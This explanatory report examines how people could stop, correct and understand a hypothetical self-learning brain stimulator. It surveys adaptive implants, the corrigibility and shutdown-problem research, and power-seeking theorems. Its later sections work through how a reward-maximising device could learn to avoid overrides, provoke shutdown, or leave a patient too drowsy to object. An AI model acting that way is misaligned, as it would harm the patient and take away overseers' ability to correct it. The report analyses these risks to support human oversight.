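# Keeping human control of a self-improving AI system inside a person's body

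## What would it mean to control an AI system inside someone's body?

Deep brain stimulation relieves symptoms of Parkinson's disease, such as tremor. A surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain, and a battery-powered generator sends electrical pulses through them. Usually, a neurologist chooses the frequency and strength of the pulses, and both stay constant until the next visit. A self-improving stimulator would choose these settings itself. It would record a signal from the brain, adjust the frequency and strength many times a minute, check how the signal responded, and shift its later choices towards whatever worked. After a year, it would be using settings, and a way of choosing them, that no clinician had picked.

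That device is hypothetical, and nobody today has a general, self-improving AI system in their body. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) still describes adaptive machine learning as something that brain stimulators are likely to use in future. But some of the parts exist. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023) describes tests of learned controllers in four patients at Duke University Medical Center. If implants continue to develop in this direction, what would people need to stop them, correct them and know what they are doing?

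### How the stimulator learns

A closed-loop device measures the body and adjusts its own output in response, without a person deciding each change. In adaptive deep brain stimulation, the closed-loop form of the treatment, the implant records a brain signal and adjusts the strength of its current in response. The signal is a biomarker, a measurable indicator of how ill the person is. In Parkinson's disease, a common choice is beta power, the strength of the brain's rhythm between 13 and 30 hertz, which tends to rise with the severity of the disease.

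A closed-loop device can follow a fixed rule, such as raising the current as beta power rises, without learning anything. A device that learns can be trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more of a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, and its reward function is the formula that turns its measurements into the reward. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) describes close to the simplest possible version, in a simulated brain. The program receives the average beta power and, every two milliseconds, either sends a pulse or doesn't.

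Carter, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*, built something closer to the imagined stimulator, again in simulation. Every tenth of a second their program receives six numbers that summarise the activity of a model brain and picks a frequency (up to 185 hertz) and a current strength. It then gets a score:

r = −0.68 · r₁ − 0.32 · r₂

Here r₁ is the biomarker, the power of a slow rhythm in one region of the model, and r₂ is a penalty for power use. The penalty is a weighted sum, 85 per cent frequency and 15 per cent current strength. Frequency gets the larger weight because repeated stimulation at high frequency can cause a weak voice, trouble with eye movements and nausea. Carter and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error, and no other part of the formula accounts for the patient's nausea.

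The trained controller beat constant stimulation on both terms it was scored on, with a biomarker 7.35 per cent lower and 31 per cent less power. Even with the penalty, it averaged 135 hertz, slightly above the constant setting of 130, and saved power by using less current. The biomarker was 2,200 in the simulated healthy brain and 3,140 in the diseased one. Constant stimulation lowered it to 1,360 and the learned controller to 1,260. Both results are well below the healthy value, but the larger overshoot scores better because the formula rewards a lower biomarker regardless of what is normal. A second biomarker, which the reward left out, landed near its healthy value, and a model with ten neurons per region can't establish whether the overshoot would matter in a person. But the design has, from the start, a gap between what the controller is rewarded for and what is good for the patient.

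Carter and colleagues want the training to continue in live patients, so that each device adapts to its owner without further tuning by a neurologist. Patients would make fewer trips to a clinic, but they would also lose the regular occasion for a person to check how they are doing and decide whether the settings still make sense.

### Four degrees of self-modification

Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own settings, policy, code or goal. These kinds of change differ so much that a safeguard against one may be useless against another.

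The mildest form of self-improvement is tuning a setting within limits. The neurologist sets the lowest and highest current, and the stimulator adjusts the current between them, so it can only use settings that the neurologist has already approved.

Learning a new policy goes further. Each setting may still lie within the approved range while the settings together form a new pattern over time that nobody approved, such as strong output in the evening, weak output on waking and sharp bursts when the patient stands up. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* is an unsigned essay on brain interfaces and so a weak source, but it fairly describes the risk that a controller that keeps updating its policy can drift gradually and silently away from the behaviour its makers validated.

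An AI system can also change itself by rewriting its code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that programs that alter their own instructions while running have a long history. Some recent research agents put the part that does the task and the part that modifies it into one editable program, so the procedure for making changes can also be changed. A stimulator built this way could rewrite the routine that filters the brain signal, as well as any software that enforces the highest permitted current.

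The last kind of change is to the goal, which for the stimulator means editing the reward function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) treats this separately from changes of policy, and one of its theorems shows why. An agent that rates its future by whatever goal it will hold by then does best by swapping its goal for one that gives every possible history the maximum score. A stimulator that did this would record perfect scores while the tremor came back.

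Other authors divide the subject differently. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, draw the main line between adjusting parameters in a fixed design, which is ordinary machine learning, and inspecting and rewriting one's own logic or learning rules, which they count as true self-improvement. By that standard, tuning and policy learning are both ordinary machine learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, distinguish five things that a learner can change: its update rules, the range of functions it can represent, how its parts are connected, the computing substrate it runs on, and the filter that decides which edits to accept. Their analysis takes the agent's utility as given and examines how the edits affect its ability to learn. This is a reasonable way to get theorems, but it leaves out a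 change of goal, which a patient might fear most.

The four degrees track how much of the device's behaviour a person could have approved in advance. They are not a scale of danger, because a badly chosen range can injure someone even if the device never learns, and a rewritten routine might only save battery. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does rank the ways software agents improve themselves by risk. It rates an update to a model's weights "very high", the same as a change of architecture and above writing new skills into a library. But those ratings are judgements about software, and nobody has measured the equivalent for implants.

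### Where the learning happens, and who may step in

The learning part of the stimulator could run on the implant, on a worn unit or phone, or on the manufacturer's servers. Battery life and speed favor running it outside the implant, which has little power to spare for training a network. But privacy favors keeping data near the body, and *Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues for keeping raw brain signals on the implant or a nearby hub.

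Where the learning happens greatly affects how a person can override the device, meaning stop, limit or reverse what it is doing. If it happens in the implant, the only current copy of the policy is inside the patient, and nobody sees it change unless the implant reports the change. If it happens on a phone, the patient can switch the phone off, and the implant then keeps using the last policy it received or switches to a simple, fixed fallback mode. If it happens on the maker's servers, the maker can freeze learning for every patient in one step, but it could also send every patient a bad update over the same connection.

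Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt running systems, that with AI agents "a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere". This could easily happen with the stimulator. A patient who closes the phone app stops the learning on the phone, but the stimulator still delivers current, and the maker may still be training next month's policy on data the phone uploaded last week.

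The overseer, the one entitled to override the system, could be the patient, a clinician, the maker or a regulator. The patient feels the effects hour by hour but can't see the policy. A clinician can compare symptoms with settings, but mostly at appointments. The maker has the code and the logs but may never have met the patient, and a regulator sees reports about thousands of devices but none of them closely. Perez breaks the power to stop into what a stop can technically reach, who has the authority to order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts, and he criticises current law for attending mainly to the technical part. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that high-risk systems have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". Perez objects that the rule doesn't specify who may press the button or what a safe state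 is. This matters for the stimulator, because a safe state could mean zero current or the constant settings that the neurologist chose last spring.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Most of the vocabulary in the theory of AI systems that accept intervention comes from one paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The table lists the paper's four requirements, alongside what the stimulator would have to do to meet each one and how each compares with the narrower shutdown problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes that problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

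| Corrigibility requires that the system | In the stimulator | Part of the shutdown problem? |
|---|---|---|
| tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off | A command to stop, or to load new settings, takes effect | Turning off, yes; altering, no |
| does not manipulate or deceive the people in charge | Its logs are accurate, and it never selects a stimulation pattern because that pattern makes a stop less likely | Only where it bears on the button |
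| repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them | It raises an alarm when the stop command no longer gets through | No |
| preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down as it builds subsystems or modifies itself | The stop command still works after the device rewrites its code, and it reaches any copy on the phone | No |

The literature also uses "corrigibility" for a second list of conditions. For their mathematical model, Soares and colleagues also wrote down five conditions on an agent's utility function: the agent should shut down when the button is pressed, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents these five as the definition of corrigibility. They leave out the duty to repair or report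 a broken safety measure, a serious omission for a device that has to work for years inside a body.

The rule against a system causing its own shutdown also fits medicine awkwardly. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the rule because a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to switch it off. In his view, the right shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances. A less extreme, medical example is a stimulator that detects a failing electrode. It should sound an alarm, which will often lead somebody to turn the stimulator off.

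None of this is a problem for simple machines. Soares and colleagues say it is straightforward to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which cannot interfere with its own shutdown, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. A stimulator that tunes its current within limits cannot interfere with its shutdown either. The theory applies when a system's behaviour can influence whether it is stopped.

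Stopping the system is only one of the powers people would want. Suppose the stimulator has started giving strong pulses late in the evening and the patient sleeps badly. Pressing the off-switch would end the treatment along with the pulses. Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction" for roughly this reason. Shutdown also has several stages. *Human Control* (2023) separates the person's request, the system's decision to obey, and the actual shutdown of the system and any subagents, and a fault can occur between any two of them.

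Correcting the device means making a lasting change to what it does while it keeps working. The clinician could lower the evening current by hand, but a device that keeps learning from the same reward may return to the old pattern within weeks. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises the more serious possibility that a system which edits its own learning machinery can make itself resistant to later updates, so that feedback from people no longer changes much. The argument is theoretical and concerns agents far more flexible than any implant.

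Understanding the device means knowing why it chose those evening pulses. The cause might be that the patient's medication wears off at nine and the beta rhythm rises, or that a sensor has shifted. A clinician can return the device to last month's policy without knowing the cause, and an engineer can find the cause in the logs without having authority to change a setting. These powers are separate, and even together they don't guarantee good treatment. Nayebi proves, for a simple model, that a system can meet the conditions for accepting shutdown and still do more harm than good, and that a beneficial system can fail to meet them.

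### What the body changes

Work on shutdown usually pictures a machine in one place and its programmers in another. Three features of the implanted case break that picture.

A brain device acts on the person who oversees it. Tesink and colleagues note that closed-loop brain devices can become closely involved in modifying and creating the mental states behind a person's actions. Deciding to press an off-switch is one of those actions. The influence can be benign, as when a device improves a patient's movement and so makes it easier to reach the switch. Even a simple stimulator can affect whether its owner stops it, because its ordinary output goes to the brain, which makes that decision.

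Switching off the device may also do harm, since the symptoms it was suppressing can return. Some of the formal results depend on shutdown being harmless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) lists "never harmful to shut down" among the conditions of one well-known guarantee. That condition can fail for a patient who depends on stimulation, so the guarantee doesn't apply as it stands.

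Reaching the hardware may also require surgery. Staff in a data centre can walk up to a rack and cut the power, but an implant is ordinarily reached by wireless command, which its own software has to receive and carry out. A device that rewrites its code may have changed that software. If the command fails, the remaining option is to operate, with the usual surgical risks. A physical cut-off that doesn't depend on the software therefore has to be implanted with the device, or the patient will need a second operation to add one.

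## How far do implants and worn devices already adjust themselves?

Part of the imagined stimulator is already on sale. On 20 February 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an adaptive mode for Medtronic's Percept brain stimulators. Other implants and worn devices also adjust themselves, some with more freedom. They differ in what they measure, what they change, whether they learn while in use, and who sets their limits.

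### Adaptive brain stimulation

According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), the Percept implant measures brain rhythms between 8 and 30 hertz around the stimulating electrode, a range that includes the beta rhythm. The implant adjusts only the strength of the current, while the frequency and length of the pulses stay as the clinician set them.

The clinician chooses between two modes. With a single threshold, the current rises whenever the signal is above the threshold and falls whenever it is below. With two thresholds, the current rises when the signal is above the upper one, falls when the signal is below the lower one, and holds steady in between. According to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, the fast single-threshold mode is meant to shorten long bursts of beta activity, while the slower dual-threshold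 mode follows the rise and fall of beta over hours as each dose of medication wears off and the next takes effect.

In both modes the clinician must enter a minimum and a maximum current that are safe for that patient. The clinician can also set how long the signal must stay past a threshold before the current changes, and how long the current then takes to ramp, from a quarter of a second to 30 minutes. The rule does not change with experience, so the implant keeps responding to a given signal in the same way unless someone reprograms it.

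Patients can pause this device's adaptive mode from a handset. The implant then falls back to stimulating at a constant level that the clinician programmed.

Medtronic built the adaptive feature into Percept implants years before the US approval but left it disabled. It has sold the feature in Japan since 2020. Approval required no new hardware, and clinicians can use software to turn the feature on in people who already have the implant. How much an implant adjusts itself can therefore change long after the surgery.

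The main evidence comes from the ADAPT-PD trial, reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). The trial enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already doing well on constant stimulation. Those who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days in each, in random order and without knowing which was which. Those who tolerated only one used that one. Participants could then continue for another ten months.

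The main test was modest. Participants kept a diary of "on-time", the hours when their symptoms were well controlled, and the researchers counted the on-time without troublesome involuntary movements. A participant passed if adaptive stimulation didn't reduce those hours by more than a set margin compared with constant stimulation, and the trial succeeded if at least half of the participants passed. The margin was originally one standard deviation. The researchers later added a limit of two hours a day, so someone who lost an hour and a half of good time every day would still have passed. By that standard, 91 per cent passed in the dual-threshold mode and 79 per cent in the single-threshold mode.

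The percentages also leave out anyone who could tolerate neither mode. The researchers evaluated 40 people in one mode and 35 in the other. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review, reports that 30 people tried both, so 45 of the 68 were evaluated in at least one mode. Participants scored themselves and knew when they had moved from constant to adaptive stimulation. The trial is decent evidence that the adaptive mode is safe and about as good as constant stimulation for people who tolerate it, but the signs that it is better come from exploratory analyses.

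Single-threshold stimulation used 15 per cent less energy than constant stimulation, a smaller saving than in earlier studies. The review cites a pooled analysis of 19 earlier studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, in which the saving was about 55 per cent. Much of the earlier evidence came from short sessions or the operating theatre, which are less demanding tests than months of use at home.

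### Epilepsy and diabetes

In responsive stimulation for epilepsy, a generator in the skull records electrical activity near the place where seizures start and sends a brief train of pulses when it detects a pattern that a neurologist has programmed. The best-known system, made by NeuroPace, has been on the US market since 2013. The neurologist, not the device, learns from the recordings and adjusts both the pattern and the pulses. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues, 2026) puts these devices in the same engineering class as adaptive brain stimulators, because both respond to a brain signal, keep their output within safety bounds, and have to run the whole implant on milliwatts.

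Automated insulin delivery leaves more of the treatment to the device. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts how much insulin a worn pump delivers. In many systems, the clinician and the user still enter a background rate and a dose per gram of carbohydrate, and the program adjusts delivery around those settings. With the iLet, a pump system that the FDA cleared in 2023, the user instead enters a body weight and then marks each meal as usual size, smaller or larger. The program works out the doses and keeps revising them as the person's glucose responds.

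The user of a self-adjusting insulin pump can choose among a few glucose targets, but neither the user nor the doctor sets the doses. With an ordinary pump, a doctor can compare the insulin delivered with the insulin prescribed. A self-adjusting pump has no prescribed rate, so the only check is the resulting glucose level. That is a good check because very low glucose is itself the danger, whereas beta power, a brain signal, is only a sign of how a Parkinson's patient is doing. This difference probably explains much of why a pump can safely be given freedom that a brain stimulator isn't.

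### Implants that retrain their models

Devices that read the brain have a different problem. The signals shift over days and weeks, so a decoder fitted to last month's signals can start to make mistakes. The longest record of a decoder that corrects for this by itself comes from the University of California, Davis. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates which speech sounds he intends, and language models turn the sounds into text.

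Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. He rated 92 per cent of them as at least mostly correct, including 53 per cent that were right straight away and 13 per cent that he had first corrected on screen. In formal tests, where he repeated sentences from a screen, word accuracy passed 99 per cent.

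The decoder retrains while he talks, starting to adapt to that day's signals after the first five or six sentences of a session. Each new sentence has a 67 per cent chance of going into the training set; otherwise the program holds it back for testing. Every round of training mixes data from the current day with data from three earlier days chosen at random. The program keeps the updated decoder only if it does better than the old one on the held-back sentences. This is a simple working example of the filter that Wang and colleagues study in theory, which decides which edits to accept.

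The researchers made the larger changes themselves. On day 600 they replaced the original network with a transformer, a different kind of network, which took 24 to 36 hours to train from scratch on one graphics card. Computers on a cart in the man's home do all the computing and are connected to his head by wires through the skin, so anyone in the room can stop the learning by turning off a computer. A bad update can put wrong words on a screen, where he sees them at once, but it can't send current into his brain.

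Retraining isn't always necessary. Luo, Angrick and colleagues (2023) report in *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual* that another person with ALS used a speech decoder for three months without recalibration. For a device whose errors could do more harm than a wrong word, freezing the decoder and checking it every few months might be the better choice.

A visual implant must instead write signals into the brain. *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* (UCSB Computer Science, 2026), published by one of the universities involved, describes work with a 27-year-old man who lost his sight after a brain injury. Surgeons placed a 96-channel array in his visual cortex to stimulate the tissue and record its response. The researchers trained a neural network to predict that response from the stimulation pattern and the activity in the cortex just before it. They then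 chose a target pattern of brain activity and used the model to search for the stimulation most likely to produce it. This came closer to the target than conventional methods did and used less current.

The recorded brain activity was also a better predictor than the stimulation settings of what the man reported seeing, including the size, shape and brightness of the spots of light. Identical pulses can have different effects depending on the state of the cortex when they arrive, so even a complete log of the stimulation doesn't fully record its effect on the person. This was laboratory work with one participant in a feasibility trial, and he doesn't have a self-retraining device at home.

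### Learning on the implant

The speech decoder needs a cart of computers. An implant has to run for years on a small battery and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, can't heat the tissue around it by more than about 2 °C. Two recent proposals for brain stimulators show what is possible within these limits, but so far both exist only as computer simulations and chips on a laboratory bench.

Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, use one of the lightest forms of reinforcement learning. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly from a fixed menu and keeps an average score for each item. Here the menu has 31 items: six frequencies combined with five current strengths, plus no stimulation. The reward is

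R = −0.7 · r₁ + 0.1 · r₂ − 0.2 · r₃

where r₁ is beta power, r₂ is 1 whenever no current is flowing and 0 otherwise, and r₃ measures the current used, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm tries every item once, for a second each, and discards the worst six. It then mostly repeats the best one so far, with a shrinking chance of trying another. If beta power later changes by more than a set amount, or a timer runs out, the search starts again.

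In a simulated brain, the controller almost always settled on 155 hertz at a low current. This reduced beta power to 190,000 units, compared with 896,000 in the diseased model and 348,000 in the healthy one. Gupta and colleagues treat a value below the healthy level as a sign that symptoms are under control. The controller by Carter and colleagues also overshot the healthy level.

A person can remove a setting from a menu, which is a large advantage over a neural network, where there is no equivalent entry to delete. In one simulated run, the patient reported discomfort after 75 rounds, and the program deleted the setting it had been using. It settled on the next best setting 36 rounds later.

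The search also has a drawback that the averages don't show. The algorithm has to use a setting on the patient to learn that it is bad, and the first pass includes the highest current at the highest frequency, which a real patient might feel but a simulated one does not.

Power is the larger obstacle. The lower-power of two small processors drew 92 milliwatts while the program was searching and 82 after it had settled. Gupta and colleagues consider this suitable for implants and note that three of the six existing systems they compare it with draw more. But two implants in the same comparison draw 0.5 and 2.5 milliwatts. A 5 watt-hour battery, the size Nguyen and colleagues assume for an implant, would last about two and a half days at 82 milliwatts.

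Most of the computation goes into calculating beta power, because the test signal arrived at 100,000 samples a second. The processor's memory can't hold that many at once, so the program has to analyse the signal in pieces. A real implant could sample far more slowly, as existing ones do, which would close some of the gap. Neural networks are further from practical use. Gupta and colleagues couldn't train one on either processor, and they conclude that the training in live patients that Carter and colleagues proposed has not yet been done.

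Nguyen and colleagues got a neural network to run on half a milliwatt by giving up learning on the implant. They trained a spiking network, whose units send brief pulses and use little power in between, in a simulation of a rat's brain circuit that ran about 50 times slower than real time. They then compressed the network and loaded it onto a neuromorphic chip, a processor built for such networks, where it no longer changes. The chip accepts only 16 input channels, so they averaged the signals from 80 simulated neurons in groups of five. The network chooses whether to raise, lower or keep the stimulation's frequency, pulse length and current, each within fixed bounds.

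In one simulated run that alternated between healthy and diseased states, the network delivered 80 per cent less charge than constant stimulation, while a simulated dual-threshold controller delivered 57 per cent less. Neither number is a forecast for patients, given how far savings fell between small studies and months at home. The assumed battery would power both the chip and the stimulation for about a year, which is short for an implant that takes surgery to replace. Compression also carries a risk, as 21 of 80 compressed versions did worse than no stimulation.

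### Where each device stands

The table places these devices on the previous section's scale of self-modification, which runs from tuning within limits, to learning a new policy, to rewriting code and changing the goal.

| Device | Measures | Adjusts | Learns during use | Limits come from | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic adaptive stimulation (on sale) | Brain rhythms, 8–30 Hz | Current strength | Nothing | Clinician | Tuning |
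| Responsive stimulation for epilepsy (on sale) | Activity near the seizure source | Timing of pulses | Nothing | Neurologist | Tuning at most |
| iLet insulin pump (on sale) | Glucose | Insulin dose | How much insulin this user needs | Mainly the maker | Between tuning and a new policy |
| Davis speech decoder (trial) | 256 brain electrodes | Text on a screen | How today's signals map to speech sounds | Researchers | New policy |
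| Visual implant (laboratory) | Response of the visual cortex | Stimulation pattern | Nothing unless researchers retrain it | Researchers | New policy, with people doing the training |
| Bandit stimulator (simulation) | Beta power | Frequency and current | Which of 31 settings scores best | Designers | Tuning |
| Neuromorphic stimulator (simulation) | Spikes on 16 channels | Frequency, pulse length, current | Nothing | Designers | None after loading |

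No brain stimulator on the market appears to do more than tune itself within preset limits. The FDA record confirms this for Medtronic's device. For the rest of the market, Gupta and colleagues write that reinforcement learning is not yet used in commercial devices, and that most commercial adaptive stimulators follow either fixed rules or a classifier trained in advance.

The insulin pump is harder to place on the scale. It looks like tuning because its method for revising doses stays fixed, but no clinician approved a range of doses for that particular user beforehand. The scale ranks devices by how much of their behaviour a person could have approved in advance, so the pump sits further along it than Medtronic's stimulator. The pump still doesn't rewrite its code or choose its own target.

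Learning alone doesn't move a device far up the scale. The bandit learns constantly but can only choose from a list of 31 items. The neuromorphic controller has a far richer policy, which nobody could write out as a list, but it stops learning before it reaches a patient. The stimulator imagined in this report would need a rich policy that keeps changing inside the body, and none of these projects has built that.

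### Silent degradation

Even the simplest of these devices can undergo silent degradation, in which a device keeps working as designed while its output drifts away from what the patient needs. Eight patients used Medtronic's dual-threshold mode in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*. Six chose to keep it, and the group's overall well-being improved, though the patients knew which mode they had. Programming difficulties included "artifact-related maladaptation", in which the stimulation adapted to electrical interference in the recording.

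Under the threshold rule, if movement or a heartbeat adds to the recorded signal, the reading can cross the upper threshold and raise the current. The interference is still there, so the current climbs to its upper limit and stays. If the electrode's contact with the tissue changes and the signal fades, the patient gets the lowest permitted current all day. In both cases every component works and every setting is within the approved range. The body can also change. Gupta and colleagues warn that as the disease progresses, thresholds chosen at the first calibration may no longer be the right ones. With this kind of long-term maintenance in mind, Yao, Shcherbakova and colleagues followed two patients for a year in *Full-year Open-label Tracking of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*.

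Drift is harder to catch than a crash. If a stimulator stops, symptoms usually return soon enough for the patient to connect the two events. But Parkinson's disease gets worse over the years and varies within a day, so the patient and doctor can easily blame the disease for a bad month caused by drift. The device's own records may not help, because the log contains the same signal that controls the current, including any interference that has corrupted it.

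Some failures look like success. One of the ordinary neural networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained for comparison learned to deliver almost no current, so it used 95 per cent less charge than constant stimulation but did nothing for the simulated disease. Their spiking controller stops stimulating when it loses its input, which they present as evidence that it responds to the brain. In a patient, a failed sensor would therefore end the treatment without warning unless something else raised an alarm.

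The speech decoder is better protected because its user sees every sentence and knows what he meant to say. A Parkinson's patient has no check that precise, although pausing the adaptive mode for a few days and comparing symptoms would be a start. A stimulator that learns would need an outside check even more, because if it scores itself by a signal that has drifted, it will keep adjusting its policy to suit the drift. Its scores can then improve while the patient gets worse.

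## Why would a device with a narrow goal treat human intervention as an obstacle?

A device that learns from a score shifts towards behaviour that raises the score. When a person stops the device, the score usually drops. Under some conditions, this is enough to push the device towards behaviour that people interrupt less often, whether or not that behaviour is good for them. The device doesn't need to dislike being stopped or know what a person is, because an intervention is an obstacle only in the sense that it lowers the score.

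### A score without a target

Carter and colleagues score their simulated stimulator with a formula that has no target value for the biomarker, so their learned controller overshot the healthy level even further than constant stimulation did. In the diseased model brain, the biomarker was 940 units above the healthy value, and the learned controller brought it to 940 below. Under a formula that penalised distance from the healthy value in either direction, the controller would score no better on this biomarker than leaving the disease untreated. Carter and colleagues don't make this comparison, and the two gaps aren't necessarily equally harmful.

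The formula also has no term for what the patient wants. If the patient turns the stimulation down because it is unpleasant, the device loses points as the biomarker rises and regains some as power use falls, but the patient's discomfort doesn't affect the score.

Even so, this controller could hardly learn to avoid an override. It trained in one-second episodes of ten decisions each, for at most 5,000 decisions, or about eight minutes of simulated brain activity. A patient who objects to a setting will usually do so minutes or hours later, long after the episode has ended. Overrides would affect what the device learns only if it counted reward over a much longer period. A designer might well want that, since sleep, meals and medication all change what a patient needs over a day.

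### One day with an off-switch

Suppose the imagined stimulator adds up its reward over 24 hours and holds one of two settings all day. The strong setting earns 1 point an hour but is unpleasant, and after each hour there is a 10 per cent chance that the patient overrides it. The mild setting earns 0.8 points an hour, with a 2 per cent chance of an override after each hour. After an override, the device earns nothing for the rest of the day.

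The device is sure of the first hour's reward, gets the second only if the patient hasn't intervened by then, and so on. If a is the reward per hour and p the hourly chance of an override, the expected total is

a × (1 − (1 − p)²⁴) / p

| Setting | Reward per hour | Hourly chance of override | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 10% | 9.2 |
| Mild | 0.8 | 2% | 15.4 |
| Strong, override less likely | 1 | 2% | 19.2 |
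| Mild, override impossible | 0.8 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Strong, override impossible | 1 | 0 | 24 |

With a working off-switch, the mild setting is clearly better for the device. The effect is good, because the prospect of an override keeps the device at a setting the patient can tolerate. But the device counts the patient only as a risk of interruption, even though its behaviour looks like deference. If the handset breaks and nobody can intervene, the strong setting earns 24 points and the mild one 19.2, so a device that maximises its reward goes back to the strong setting.

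Even with a working handset, the strong setting has a higher expected reward than the mild one once its own chance of an override falls below about 4 per cent an hour. The chance could fall because the patient gets used to the stimulation or the device finds a more comfortable way to deliver it. It could also fall because the stimulation makes the patient too drowsy to notice the side effects or too confused to find the handset. If it falls to 2 per cent, the expected total is 19.2 in all of these cases, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the patient feels better, no longer notices the side effects or can no longer object.

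The better setting also depends on how far ahead the device counts. Over six hours or fewer, the strong setting has the higher expected total, because an override has little time to reduce it. From seven hours on, the mild setting has the higher total. Looking further ahead therefore makes the device more sensitive to the patient's objections. That helps the patient as long as gentle treatment is the device's easiest way to avoid those objections.

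### When a stop raises the score

In the example, the device earns positive points while it runs and nothing afterwards. But both terms in the formula by Carter and colleagues are penalties, so no step can score above zero. If engineers extended the training to whole days and recorded a zero for every step after an override, the highest-scoring day would be one with an early override. The controller would then have a reason to provoke the patient into switching it off, for instance by using an uncomfortable setting.

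The engineers could instead keep scoring the brain after the stop. The biomarker would climb back towards its diseased level and the power penalty would disappear, so the override would lower the score whenever the biomarker's rise outweighed the power saving. Or they could keep the zeros after a stop and add a constant to the score for every step while the device runs, large enough to make the usual score positive. An override would then lower the total score too.

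Adding a constant to the reward at each time step changes nothing for a controller whose episodes all last the same time, because every policy gains the same amount. A designer who tests the controller only in such episodes would have no reason to think about the constant. But if people can end an episode early, the constant can determine whether the device earns more by avoiding the off-switch or by triggering it. Some proposals for making systems accept shutdown change the reward a system receives after it is stopped.

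### From one device to goals in general

The argument that a harmless goal can lead to resistance is much older than learned stimulators. In a paper on what he called basic AI drives, Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours, because they follow from pursuing the goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to the point that "being turned off means that you play no chess".

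Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its usual name, instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so sufficiently intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to share them. These aims include preserving oneself, acquiring resources and keeping one's goal unchanged. If a clinician replaces the stimulator's reward function, the device will probably score worse by the old function, so the replacement is an obstacle even though the device stays on. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, a stimulator that improved itself would get better at lowering its biomarker without coming to care about the patient.

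Researchers still dispute how strong this tendency is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires and making choices that allow more choices later. But he concluded that such an agent's choices are no more likely than not to promote its own survival, so he did not find the bias that matters most for an off-switch.

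Gallow's result is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent system will resist being turned off. It is less reassuring about a stimulator, because a stimulator's goal isn't random. The designers wrote the reward function and can work out how stopping the device would affect its reward.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the informal argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modeled the world as a finite set of states connected by actions, and shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can enter but never leave. They then examined how many reward functions have a best policy that avoids that state.

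Suppose the stimulator has 30 settings that it could hold indefinitely, plus a permanent off state. If 31 different rewards are assigned to these states in every possible order, the off state gets the highest reward in one out of every 31 orders. In the rest, a policy that maximises long-run average reward avoids the off state and settles on a working setting. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any reward function, avoiding a terminal state is best under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, provided the agent could settle in at least two other places.

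They define the power of a state as, roughly, the best long-run reward an agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only that state's reward. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, and with 30 to choose from, the power is about 0.97. Staying switched on keeps more options open, so in this sense avoiding shutdown is a way of seeking power.

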